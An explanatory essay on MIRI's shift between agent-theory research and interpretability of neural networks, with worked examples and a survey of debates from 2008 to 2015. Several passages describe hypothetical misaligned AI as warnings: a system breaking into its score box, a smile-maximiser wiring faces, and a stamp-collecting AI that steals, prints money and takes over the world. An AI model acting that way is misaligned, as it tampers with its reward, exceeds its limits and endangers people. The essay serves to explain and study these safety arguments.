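# MIRI on understanding neural networks versus building a theory of agents

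## The question and the terms needed to follow it

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risk of human extinction from AI systems far more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's *About MIRI* page, it originally aimed to speed up the creation of such systems. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that giving them human values was an unsolved problem, and the institute turned to that. In January 2013 it took its present name and told supporters that its priorities were moving toward technical research (MIRI, 2013). Luke Muehlhauser was executive director from 2011 to 2015 (*Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*). Nate Soares took over in June 2015 and is now president. According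 to chief executive Malo Bourgon in MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, the institute focused on mathematics from 2013, turned to engineering-heavy research in 2017–2020, and decided in 2023 to put policy and public communication first. Its objective in the *2024 Communications Strategy* is to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development. By November 2026 MIRI was running an advertising campaign and had plans to advertise in cinemas (rcc, 2026, *rcc's Shortform*).

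For much of the 2010s, MIRI's researchers argued that people would need a mathematical theory of agents (systems that form beliefs and choose actions in pursuit of goals) before they could build advanced AI safely. The AI that arrived came from neural networks, whose makers mostly can't explain how the networks work. Some of MIRI's leaders later praised the researchers who try to find out. This may have been a change of mind, or the praise and the old argument may concern different questions, in which case both could stand.

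### What training produces

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic, and a very small one is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose someone wants a network to report whether exactly one of two light switches is on. Call the switches a and b, with 1 for on and 0 for off. This network does the job:

- first unit = max(0, 0.8a + 0.8b)
- second unit = max(0, 2.5a + 2.5b − 2.5)
- output = 1.25 × first unit − 0.8 × second unit

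The "max(0, …)" turns any negative result into zero. When only *a* is on, the units are 0.8 and 0, and the output is 1. When both inputs are on, the units are 1.6 and 2.5, and the output is 2 − 2 = 0.

Training sets those numbers, so nobody has to choose them. It starts from random numbers, runs the network on examples and measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. Gradient descent, the standard training method, then works out which way to change each number to reduce the error, and shifts it a little that way. Suppose the number that should be 1.25 is at 1.00 partway through training, and the rest are already in place. With only a on, the output is 0.8 where it should be 1, a squared error of 0.04. The slope of that error with respect to the number is 2 × (0.8 − 1) × 0.8 = −0.32, so raising the number reduces the error. Raising it by half the size of the slope takes it to 1.16,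 and the squared error drops to about 0.005. Training a large model adjusts billions of numbers at once in this way, many times over, without anyone deciding what a unit is for.

The makers end up with a list: 0.8, 0.8, 2.5, 2.5, −2.5, 1.25, −0.8. A few minutes' work shows that the first unit counts the switches that are on, and that the second comes into play only when both are, to cancel the first. The list doesn't say so, though, and another training run could just as well end here:

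- first unit = max(0, 2a − 2b)
- second unit = max(0, 4b − 4a)
- output = 0.5 × first unit + 0.25 × second unit

Now one unit detects a alone and the other detects b alone. The two networks give the same output for every setting of the switches, but their outputs differ if someone replaces the switches with dimmers and turns both halfway.

| a | b | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|---|
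| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

A system is opaque, in the sense that matters for MIRI's argument, when people can observe its behaviour but can't explain how it works. MIRI's *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* likens today's models to black boxes. In *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, Rudner and Toner (2021) consider that term slightly wrong, because researchers can read every number and understand every operation but can't link the numbers to concepts people care about. Rudner and Toner contrast this with a model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling by multiplying each by one number. In that model, a bigger number for age means that age counts for more, given comparable units. No number in a deep network is linked so directly to anything outside the network.

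Size makes this much worse, and so does the way networks use their parts. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single units in real networks tend to respond to several unrelated things, so labelling them one at a time, as with the switches, does not work. They also cite a small network trained to do addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock. Instead of adding and carrying as a person would, the network had learned a method built on Fourier transforms, the mathematics of waves, which researchers recognised only afterwards.

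By contrast, someone who writes a chess program by hand can say what each part does, because each part was written for a purpose. One routine lists the legal moves. Another follows each move to the possible replies, and the replies to those, building a branching tree of positions. A third scores the positions at the ends of the branches, with perhaps nine points for a queen and one for a pawn. A fourth carries the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side picks its best move. The programmer may still be unable to predict the program's next move, and may lose to it every time. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, worked broadly this way.

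Transparency by design means building a system out of parts whose meaning its makers know from the start. Interpretability researchers instead start with a trained network and try to work out what its numbers represent and do. The literature doesn't always separate the two. Rudner and Toner's definition of interpretability covers both, and Sharkey and colleagues count design as one of three strands of interpretability research. The second strand explains single decisions. The third, mechanistic interpretability, aims to recover the algorithms a network has learned. Its practitioners split the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test the hypothesis. In the switch example, the parts are the two units, the hypothesis is that the first one counts, and the half-turned dimmers are a test.

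The two approaches fail in different ways. Transparency by design needs a method for building systems with the abilities people want, and nobody has written by hand a program that does what a large language model does. Interpretability starts with networks that already have those abilities, but it may never explain how they work. In 2021, Rudner and Toner recommended using simpler models that people can read directly wherever such models are good enough. That leaves open what to do when they aren't.

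### What agent theory studies

Agent theory, which MIRI calls agent foundations, is the mathematical study of how idealised reasoners and decision-makers should form beliefs, make choices, and reason about themselves. One of its problems is what probability a reasoner should give to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7 before it has calculated that digit.

Most people would say the chance that the digit is a 7 is about one in ten. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) explain in *Logical Induction* that ordinary probability theory rules out that answer. Under one of its laws, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. If the digit is a 7, that is a mathematical truth, so every statement implies it, including 1 + 1 = 2. A perfectly consistent reasoner must therefore already be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the digit isn't a 7, the same law forces the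 probability to zero. The theory works well for uncertainty about the world, such as how an unseen coin toss landed, but it can't represent uncertainty that comes only from not having finished thinking.

They propose an imaginary stock market in which each mathematical statement is a share that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The share's price is the reasoner's probability. The prices count as reasonable if no trader who uses an efficiently computable strategy, and can lose only a limited amount, could make unlimited profits. Suppose shares in "this digit is a 7" kept selling at 30 cents for one digit after another. Only about a tenth of them would pay out, so a trader could sell them indefinitely and get rich. The price therefore has to settle near ten cents, as long as there is no quick way to guess the digits. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an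 algorithm can meet this standard, but said it was no use in practice. It wastes computing power, and most of its guarantees hold only in the long run. The paper opens with the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that most mathematicians believed for generations without a proof. Levent Alpöge and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, proved it in November 2026, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*, but the proof doesn't settle how confident anyone should have been beforehand.

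Other problems in the field concern agents that are part of the world they act on. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from the outside, can hold the whole game in his head, and never has to think about himself. Mathematicians have a good model of an ideal Alexei, which considers every computable environment, gives simpler ones more weight, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Emmy lives inside her world, is smaller than it, and is made of the same stuff, so she has to reason about her own decisions as part of that world. This leads to strange failures. For example, suppose an agent that searches for proofs about its own behaviour is offered five dollars or ten. It can prove that taking the ten would yield nothing, and so take the five. The proof is valid because the agent never takes the ten,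 and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true.

A remark by Demski and Garrabrant connects this theory to neural networks. They say the only methods of optimisation anyone has amount to finding things "that we don't understand" and checking whether they achieve the goal. Gradient descent, which is used to train neural networks, fits that description. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), an earlier MIRI agenda, had argued that some of the theory has to come first where mistakes could be fatal. It called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals, and "alignment" has since become the usual name for getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.

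### Four questions

A statement about opaque networks can be an answer to any of these:

1. Danger. Is it unsafe to run a powerful system that nobody can inspect?
2. Feasibility. Can people come to understand trained networks deeply enough, and in time?
3. Sufficiency. If they can, is agent theory still needed?
4. Division of labour. Who should do which work, and what should funders pay for?

Someone could answer no to the first question by pointing out that doctors rely on trials to prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully knows. MIRI's side replies that trials work because a drug doesn't plan, while a capable enough system may find courses of action that no test covered. The second question includes a deadline, so its answer can be no even if it would be yes given more time.

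Sufficiency is the hardest of these terms to keep clear, and the dimmer example helps. Anyone can understand both switch networks completely, and so know that at half power one outputs 1 and the other outputs 0. But nothing inside either network determines which output is correct. That depends on what "exactly one is on" should mean for a dimmer, which somebody has to decide. The case for agent theory is that somebody must also define "reasons well" and "pursues this goal", with far more at stake, and that people who examine a powerful network without an account of those things won't know what to look for. The counterargument is that the dimmer example required only a decision about what was wanted, not a theory, and that closely studying real networks might supply the missing concepts. Much of the dispute over whether interpretability could replace agent theory depends on which of these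 views is closer to the truth.

Someone can also change their answer to one of these questions without changing the others. Imagine a researcher who in 2015 thinks that opaque systems are dangerous, that trying to decipher trained networks is hopeless, that theory is indispensable, and that donors should fund theory. Five years later a team deciphers part of a network. The researcher now says that deciphering looks possible, praises the team, and wants donors to support it. The researcher has changed their answers on feasibility and funding but not on danger or sufficiency, so they can praise the team and still believe that theory is needed.

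MIRI's own change of strategy in 2023 was partly like this. In its update, MIRI maintains as emphatically as ever that smarter-than-human AI threatens extinction. It changed its priorities because its leaders had lost hope that technical work would succeed in time and gained some hope that governments might act. Staff who agreed about the danger could still disagree about where to put the effort. In a footnote, Lisa Thiergart dissents from the new priorities and argues that MIRI has more to offer through research in the medium to long term.

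### Whose view is "MIRI's view"?

That footnote is one reason to be careful with the phrase. Bourgon describes MIRI as people who share "a loose set of intuitions", and adds that if a stereotypical MIRI belief turns out to be wrong, they should just drop it. Another footnote reports a poll of most of MIRI's researchers in autumn 2023 on when human-level general AI would arrive. The median answer was 9 years, and one person said 52.

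Some documents are evidence of MIRI's position as an organisation at the time they were published. *The Problem* (2024) sets out "the current view of MIRI's research scientists", and a recent post by Aaron Scher on MIRI's updates page carries an endorsement from Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky on MIRI's behalf. Leaders' remarks carry weight because leaders choose what the institute works on, but they are still personal remarks, and some are quite casual. *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, for example, is a lightly edited transcript of an online chat from September 2021. A researcher's post is evidence of that researcher's views. When Buck Shlegeris took questions from the public in November 2019, in *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, he said that his answers would be personal views and that no one else at MIRI would check them. Researchers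 also write up outsiders' arguments, sometimes without adopting them.

Shlegeris mentioned that about half his job was technical work, most of it on research that MIRI kept private by default, so we can't infer much about what MIRI's staff thought of neural networks from a period without public statements about them.

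## 2013: MIRI's review of transparency in safety-critical systems

MIRI's August 2013 post *Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, by executive director Luke Muehlhauser, surveyed how well people can inspect the workings of different kinds of AI. By then Yudkowsky had been warning for at least five years that a neural network may learn something other than what its makers intended.

### Tanks and smiles

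Yudkowsky's best-known warning is a story from *Magical Categories* (2008). The US Army wanted a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of empty forest, trained the network on half of them, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tried it on new photographs, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather rather than tanks.

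This probably never happened. When Yudkowsky told the story, he said that he had never found an original source and that it might not be fact. In *Detecting Tanks*, Jeff Kaufman traced it to a 1992 paper that already called it a "legend". The writer Gwern Branwen collected about two dozen versions in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. They differ on the decade, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the giveaway was clouds, shadows or how the film was developed. The most likely origin is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who emailed Yudkowsky about it in February 2013. Some fifty years earlier, at a talk about a network that detected tanks, Fredkin had suggested from the audience that it was only telling bright pictures from dim ones. Branwen found no evidence that anyone ever confirmed this, and thinks that people retelling the story came to present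 the suggestion as fact.

Yudkowsky's argument doesn't need the story to be true, because examples alone never determine what a learner will learn. Two light switches have four possible settings, and there are sixteen ways to sort those settings into "yes" and "no". If someone labels three of the four, two of the sixteen ways still fit. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, and any training set leaves almost all of them unlabelled. The learning method determines which of the remaining sortings the network learns. Yudkowsky argued that the correct one depends on what people wanted, which isn't in the data.

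In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might count tiny molecular smiley faces as happiness and fill the galaxy with them. Hibbard thought this absurd, because a superintelligence would surely recognise faces better than people do. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he added that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for machines that learn from reward, with feed-forward neural networks, a specific algorithm.

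Hibbard had a point, since a flaw in one algorithm doesn't mean that every system that learns from reward is flawed. But Yudkowsky's second objection doesn't depend on the algorithm. Suppose the machine learns exactly what people mean by a smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, but once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Someone who inspected this machine's recogniser would find nothing wrong, because the mistake was in choosing smiles as the goal.

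The first objection has held up less well than the second. Branwen cites an experiment by Torralba and Efros (2011), in which a classifier recognised cars with 57% accuracy in one collection of photographs and 36% in another. That is a serious drop, but much smaller than the one in the tank story. Branwen would rather people stopped telling that story and worried about systems that pursue the wrong objective, which is close to Yudkowsky's point about smiles.

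Yudkowsky also objected to opacity itself. In a 2008 book chapter on AI and global risk, he wrote that users of neural networks have no idea how the networks reach their decisions, and that nobody could easily change this because the technique's developers weren't thinking about long-term safety. That December he criticised the hope of building a mind without understanding minds. The LessWrong user MinibearRex, in *[SEQ RERUN] Artificial Mysterious Intelligence*, passes on a summary that calls it a common failure to try to create an intelligence without knowing what intelligence is.

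### The bank and the aeroplane

Muehlhauser's survey quotes *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a then-unpublished handbook chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Yudkowsky. They imagine a bank that uses machine learning to recommend which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the algorithm never sees an applicant's race. Yet the approval rate for black applicants keeps falling, and when the algorithm is tested on ten equally qualified people, it accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the algorithm is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why. If it is a decision tree, which sorts applicants through a series of simple questions, an auditor can follow the questions and might discover that the algorithm uses address records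 to pick out people who were born or used to live in poor areas.

An auditor needs to explain only one kind of decision. Later in the chapter, Bostrom and Yudkowsky discuss machines with general intelligence, where the task is much bigger. Such a machine would act in situations its engineers never imagined, so nobody could list the safe behaviours in advance. The engineers would have to verify what the system is trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare this to insisting that an aeroplane's design is very safe while having no idea how it will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings. They think inspecting the machine's "cognitive design" might justify such confidence. The inspection would have to reveal the machine's aims, though, and MIRI's first research agenda took up that problem the following year.

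### The common view and its limits

Muehlhauser described "one common view" of transparency and reliability to raise difficulties for it. In his LessWrong announcement of the post, *Transparency in safety-critical systems*, he called the view "not universal by any means" and asked which parts were wrong or didn't fit general AI. The ranking below is therefore his account of what many engineers thought. He thanked Yudkowsky, among others, for comments on the post, but this doesn't show whether Yudkowsky agreed with it.

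The common view is that testing a system from outside gives some confidence in it, and that seeing how it works gives people further ways to check it. Unfortunately, the most capable methods tend to be the least transparent. Muehlhauser quotes Nusser (2009), who reports that engineers in safety-related fields distrust even very accurate neural networks, because nobody can prove that the networks will perform well on every possible combination of inputs. Neural networks are opaque for the reason that the switch networks illustrate. Programs that people "evolve" by making random changes and keeping whatever works are opaque too. Evolved programs often contain a lot of irrelevant code around a working core, and finding that core by hand can be nearly impossible.

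Muehlhauser considers logic-based systems clearer than neural networks. Their developers usually write each piece of knowledge by hand as a statement with an exact meaning, so a reader can look for contradictions and trace how the system reached a conclusion. He also considers Bayesian networks, which link variables by probabilities, clearer than neural networks. But he warns that a Bayesian network with hundreds of nodes that match no human concept may be no easier to understand than a large neural network.

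Some logic-based systems also allow formal verification, a mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification. Chip makers use it, especially since a flaw in one processor cost Intel $500 million, and engineers have applied it to pacemakers, rail controls and flight software. Muehlhauser acknowledges that even these methods, the most transparent in his survey, have limits. He quotes Fox (1993), who considered them slow, difficult and perhaps practical only for modest applications, and who noted that a proof is only as good as the specifier's foresight. A team could prove that a pacemaker's program always sends a pulse soon after a missed beat, but the patient could still die if a wire came loose and nobody had thought to include that in the specification. Bowen and Hinchey (1995) add that in one celebrated project, engineers applied formal techniques to only about a tenth of the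 system.

### Two ways into a trained network

The survey mentions some early attempts to make neural networks less opaque. One is rule extraction, for which Muehlhauser cites Taylor (2005). Researchers look for a set of rules, in terms that people understand, that gives the same answers as the network, and then carry out their safety analysis on the rules. Suppose the bank has a tiny network with three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: whether the applicant has a steady job (*j*), has savings (*s*), and used to live in a poor district (*p*). Training has produced these numbers:

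- first unit = max(0, 1.5j + 1.5s − 1.5)
- second unit = max(0, j + s − 2p)
- score = 0.6 × first unit + 0.7 × second unit

The bank approves anyone who scores above 0.5. Because a job and savings count equally, six cases cover everything.

| Job, savings | Poor district | First unit | Second unit | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| one of them | no | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | approve |
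| both | no | 1.5 | 2 | 2.3 | approve |
| neither | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| one of them | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 | reject |
| both | yes | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9 | approve |

Two rules reproduce the whole table. People who have never lived in a poor district need a job or savings, and people who have lived in one need both. A court could understand these rules, and the bank would have to justify them. This example works by checking every case, but forty yes-or-no inputs give about a trillion cases. A practical method therefore has to simplify, and anything people prove about the simplified rules holds for the network only where the two agree.

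The other method, now usually called activation maximisation, appears in one of Muehlhauser's notes, which cites Ng (2011). Researchers look for the input that activates a unit most strongly. For example, a unit might multiply the brightness of one pixel by 3 and of its neighbour by 4, then add the results. Making the picture brighter would always increase the total, so the search needs a limit, such as requiring the squares of the two brightnesses to add up to 1. Lighting only the first pixel then gives 3, and lighting only the second gives 4. The highest total is 5, from brightnesses of 0.6 and 0.8. These are in the same proportion as 3 and 4, so the picture shows the pattern the unit responds to. Ng used the technique to see what visual features a network had learned from images, and Chris Olah later developed this kind of visualisation much further.

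Tools like these can catch the sort of mistake in the tank story. Branwen describes a 2017 test by Henderson and Rothe, who quoted Yudkowsky's version of the story as a reason for building their visualisation tool. The network they examined still recognised the tank in a picture when they covered the sky, but had trouble when they covered the treads.

In 2013 Muehlhauser called rule extraction "fairly primitive" and not yet widely applicable, but thought further research could make it more useful and popular. This informed his main practical suggestion, that people could improve the odds that future AI is safe by investing disproportionately in transparent methods and in techniques for making opaque methods more transparent. A MIRI publication was thus already recommending both transparency by design and what people now call interpretability research a year before the institute published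 its first technical agenda.

### Three open questions and the replies

Muehlhauser ended with three doubts about the common view. First, a logic-based system with 200 rules might be clearer than a Bayesian network with 200 nodes, but he wasn't sure that this would hold for 100,000 of each. People can at least query the Bayesian network for the probability of a claim, and they can't necessarily do that with the rules. One commenter on the LessWrong announcement objected that this works only if some node corresponds exactly to the claim and people know which node it is. Another replied that people can use such networks to calculate many probabilities that match no single node, such as how likely one thing is given another. That's true, but people still have to know what the nodes stand for before they can make the query.

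Another commenter thought that nobody can check a sufficiently complex system, however clear its design, so designers would do better to make its results easy to check. With sorting, for example, confirming that a list is in order takes less work than putting it in order. The commenter also proposed building in checks at every layer. Someone replied that this is a form of transparent verification, because engineers need to see the parts to prove that each one works and then that the combination works.

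His second question was whether "logic-based" and "Bayesian" are the right categories, since people can use either to express the same probabilistic model of the world. A commenter proposed instead that a system is transparent if people can write valid proofs about how it behaves. This test has the advantage of not depending on labels, but it is very hard to meet. A network would still count as a black box to someone who knew roughly what every part of it did but could prove nothing about it.

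The third question was how much transparency belongs to the system and how much to the tool people use to inspect it. The same commenter thought that even the best tool would leave a neural network opaque unless it produced a formal and meaningful model of the network's behaviour, in which case nobody would need to run the network. That last conclusion doesn't follow, because the model might be slower or less accurate than the network. People would then run the network and use the model to check it.

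Another commenter doubted that transparency helps at all, arguing that reviewers who read a program's code and comments absorb its author's assumptions and skip tests they would otherwise have run. The best reply used the example of quicksort, a standard sorting method. The version that always splits the list around its first item needs about 11,000 comparisons to sort a random list of 1,000 items, and a thousand tests on random lists might reveal nothing wrong. If the list is already in order, it needs 499,500. Anyone who reads the code, whether attacker or defender, can work out which list causes the problem. The sceptic replied that any serious tester would have tried such a list anyway. That is fair for quicksort, whose weakness programmers have known for decades, but less reassuring for a new kind of system whose weaknesses nobody knows yet.

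### The survey on danger, feasibility, sufficiency and labour

Muehlhauser himself says that reliability should come before capability in safety-critical systems, especially in general AI. That is a fairly clear answer on danger, although he also reports that outside testing can provide some confidence. He is more hopeful about feasibility than Yudkowsky was in 2008. Yudkowsky had written that nobody could easily make neural networks less opaque, whereas Muehlhauser treats the effort as early and worth funding. These views don't flatly contradict each other, since difficult work can still deserve funding.

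Muehlhauser doesn't ask whether people who fully understood a trained network would still need a theory of agents. His warning about specifications comes closest, because proving that a system meets its specification helps little if nobody knows how to specify good behaviour. One commenter asked how sure he was that a transparent program could be powerful enough to be a "Friendly AI", Yudkowsky's term for an advanced AI that is safe and benefits people. If no transparent program could be, transparency by design fails, and the choice is between deciphering opaque systems and not building them.

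He doesn't say who should do either kind of work, so we can't tell from the survey what MIRI meant to do with its own staff. Two months later, a participant in *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a record from the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued for starting technical work on Friendly AI "since no one else will". The participant also expected that some strategic insights would come only from doing that research. Someone could hold this view and still want other people to work on neural networks, which already had a large research field.

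## 2014–2015: theory as the means of inspecting a system

MIRI set out its plan for that technical work in 2014, when Soares and Fallenstein listed the open problems in agent theory that they wanted solved before anyone built a smarter-than-human system. In July 2015, two months after becoming executive director, Soares explained how MIRI chose such problems in a fundraising post, *MIRI's Approach*. He wrote that the aim was to have the tools needed "to inspect and analyze smarter-than-human search processes" before deploying them.

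In 2015 MIRI's director wanted people to be able to look inside a system, but he thought nobody yet had the concepts to make an inspection informative. So he didn't regard inspection as a rival to theory.

### A circuit that worked for the wrong reason

Soares begins by claiming that it is dangerous to create a powerful AI system without understanding why it works. His example, which the 2014 agenda also uses, is an experiment in which Bird and Layzell (2002) had a computer evolve designs for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regularly repeating signal. Engineers normally build oscillators with capacitors, but one evolved circuit used none. It used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio aerial to pick up a signal from a nearby computer, which it then amplified.

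That circuit passed its test, but it would have failed in a room without a computer. A simulation with only the features that Bird and Layzell considered relevant wouldn't have revealed the problem, because the simulated tracks couldn't have received radio signals. Soares and Fallenstein expect the problem to be worse with a superintelligent machine that searches for plans, since it may find strategies that its programmers never imagined. They see a definite danger and conclude that even extensive testing, combined with a gut feeling that the system will go on working, isn't enough.

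One experiment is weak support for this. When Soares posted his essay on LessWrong as So8res, a reader called LawrenceC asked whether there were other examples, since MIRI's writings kept citing this one. Soares replied that he had written all of those documents, that this was the first example to come to mind, and that there were others from the 1990s. The argument doesn't depend much on the circuit, because a search keeps whatever scores well, however it got the score, and testers can check only for the tricks they have thought of.

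Soares and Fallenstein say that, beyond testing a system, people should understand precisely what problem it is supposed to solve and why that particular system will solve it. The second has to wait until the system exists, but theorists can start on the first straight away, and most of the agenda is about that. The agenda therefore covers only half of what Soares and Fallenstein thought necessary. For a trained network, the other half would presumably include finding out what the network had learned, although they don't discuss this.

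### A learner that can never learn

Soares shows how a concept can make inspection informative by imagining neural network researchers who have never heard of probability theory. He thinks they would get quite far with substitutes of their own. But they couldn't talk about priors, or identify things their systems can't learn by looking for places where a prior is zero.

A prior is the probability a learner gives a hypothesis before seeing any evidence. After each observation, the learner multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to one. Because zero times anything is zero, a hypothesis with a prior of zero stays at zero.

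Suppose two learners watch a series of coin flips. Both give a probability of about one half to the coin being fair and about one half to it landing heads three times in four. In fact, the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails. Learner A gives that possibility a probability of zero, and learner B gives it one in a million.

| Flips seen | A: coin is fair | A: next flip is heads | B: flips alternate | B: next flip is heads |
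|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 62.5% | 0.0001% | 62.5% |
| 10 | 81% | 55% | 0.2% | 55% |
| 20 | 95% | 51% | 67% | 84% |
| 30 | 99% | 50% | 99.95% | 99.98% |

B works out the pattern, while A never does and becomes 99% sure of something false. Yet their forecasts differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point over the first ten flips, so a tester who stopped there would rate them equally good. Someone who looked inside both learners could spot the fault before the first flip, but only if they knew what a prior was. Otherwise they would see a 0 in one and a 0.000001 in the other and have no reason to care about the difference.

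Later theoretical work revealed faults that a check for zero probabilities would miss. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent like Alexei, the video-game player in *Embedded Agency*, gives every computable environment some probability. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows that a "dogmatic" prior can make AIXI stick to one course of action as long as its expected rewards don't fall too close to zero. AIXI then explores too little to gather the evidence that would correct its beliefs.

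AIXI itself also has a fault. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, it succeeds by assuming that the real world is among its hypotheses. The hypotheses of an agent like Emmy, which is smaller than its world, don't include the full truth. The 2014 agenda included the question of what the learning problem is for such an agent. In a public question-and-answer session in June 2015, Soares said he would like to see a version of AIXI that copes with being part of its world within five years. The theory has taken longer than he hoped. Ten years later, in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) were working on rigorous proofs of how AIXI fails in that situation.

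### What Poe didn't know about chess

The agenda and the 2015 post both discuss an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe about the Mechanical Turk, a machine that supposedly played chess. Poe argued correctly that there was a person inside it, partly on the grounds that no machine could play chess. He thought gears could carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the one before, whereas in chess no move follows necessarily from the position, and the opponent is free to choose too.

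Claude Shannon's 1950 paper on chess programs showed that a program doesn't need to know what the opponent will do if it searches the branching tree of positions, because the tree covers every reply. No computer can search the whole tree, and Deep Blue didn't try, but programmers can use the idea to understand what their shortcuts are for.

For example, suppose a chess program scores positions by counting nine points for a queen. It captures a queen, and its opponent checkmates it on the next move. By the program's own count, the capture was a success. Someone who knows about the full tree of moves can say that the count was supposed to estimate who wins if both sides play perfectly, and that it failed here because the program didn't look far enough ahead. Soares and Fallenstein think it would be hard to justify confidence in any chess shortcut without the idea of the full tree. If people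 have to evaluate real AI systems before formalising the problems those systems are supposed to solve, they will have to rely on intuition.

The analogy is weaker than it looks because chess has a definition of winning. Shannon had to find a method, but nobody has a comparable definition of "reasons well" or "acts in people's interests". Soares adds other precedents, such as Alan Turing and Alonzo Church's theory of computation and Andrey Kolmogorov's foundations for probability, but they are all successes, so they are little evidence of how often such attempts fail. The agenda concedes that application has come before theory in many cases, and insists on theory first only where mistakes could be fatal.

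### Where is the diamond?

The 2015 post discusses opacity in most detail where Soares asks how anyone would program a computer the size of Jupiter to make as much diamond as possible.

People do know, in principle, how to use that much computing power to get a high score from an indestructible box that hands out scores. They could run a limited version of AIXI, which treats each computable environment as a guess about how the box works. It never looks inside a guess. It doesn't have to, because all it needs from each one is a predicted score. (The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan is probably to break in and change the score.)

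To pursue the goal of making diamond, a system has to find the carbon atoms in its own model of the world and check which of them are bonded to four others, rather than read a score supplied from outside. If the model is opaque, the system can't tell which parts of it represent carbon. The programmers could label the carbon atoms by hand, but if the system later discovers that atoms are made of protons, neutrons and electrons and rebuilds its model accordingly, the old label may no longer refer to anything.

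In this example the machine is inspecting itself, but a person studying a trained network has much the same trouble, because nobody can say which of the network's numbers hold the knowledge it contains. The agenda divides the problem into two questions. The first is how to find the things a goal refers to inside a given world-model, which is close to what interpretability researchers ask of a network. The second is what kinds of world-model make this possible. That question belongs to transparency by design, the approach Soares favored. He wanted an algorithm that builds its picture of the world in layers that people and the system itself can examine. He also expected any highly reliable AI to need at least some components that people had built from scratch for safety and transparency, an ambition that MIRI took much further in its 2018 "deconfusion" research.

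### Jacob Cannell's objections

Jacob Cannell, who wrote the top-rated comment on the LessWrong version, was "fairly impressed" but disagreed with most of the argument. Cannell argued that the people likely to build dangerous AI would understand it. In Cannell's view, anyone can download an optimiser and train a network blindly, but good researchers know roughly what is going on inside. Cannell compared them to the manager of an army of engineers who each work on a tiny part of a circuit.

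David Krueger, another commenter, replied that researchers understand their training methods fairly well but not the solutions those methods find, and that safety depends on the solutions. This seems right, because you can learn how gradient descent works from a paragraph and still not know what any particular network has learned.

Cannell also thought that Soares had taken an obsession with exact answers from older computer science. He argued that modern AI is more like computer graphics, in which the best programs are patchworks of special-case approximations, too complicated to analyse formally, and people judge them by experiment. Soares answered that he wasn't looking for exact solutions and would happily accept a statistical one. He pointed to the expert systems of the 1970s, which reasoned from databases of facts using many ad hoc rules. Their builders could have said that the world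 is messy and that nobody can do better than rules of thumb. But then, he said, Judea Pearl and others developed probabilistic graphical models, the family that includes Bayesian networks, and a whole class of ad hoc methods became obsolete. Cannell replied that graphical models took over quickly in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, and that ad hoc systems dominated vision, speech and robotics for decades, until neural networks began to replace them.

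If Cannell is right about that, better theory doesn't reliably produce better-performing systems. But Soares's argument depended on a different claim, that better theory produces systems whose failures people can foresee, and the history of expert systems doesn't show whether that is true.

Cannell proposed testing AI for safety long before it becomes superintelligent. Developers could start with a population of a hundred childlike AIs, keep the safest designs, and repeat this as the AIs grew more capable. Soares endorsed a reply by the user eli_sennesh, who said that this requires safety properties that people can state and that still hold when the system gets more resources. Elsewhere in the comments on *MIRI's Approach*, the user Manfred gave an example of a property that doesn't last. A childlike AI that wants stamps can only buy them. As it gets smarter, it can take a job to pay for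 stamps, steal the money, or print its own, and eventually it can take over the world and turn it into stamps. Its goal stays the same throughout, and it is harmless at first only because it has few options.

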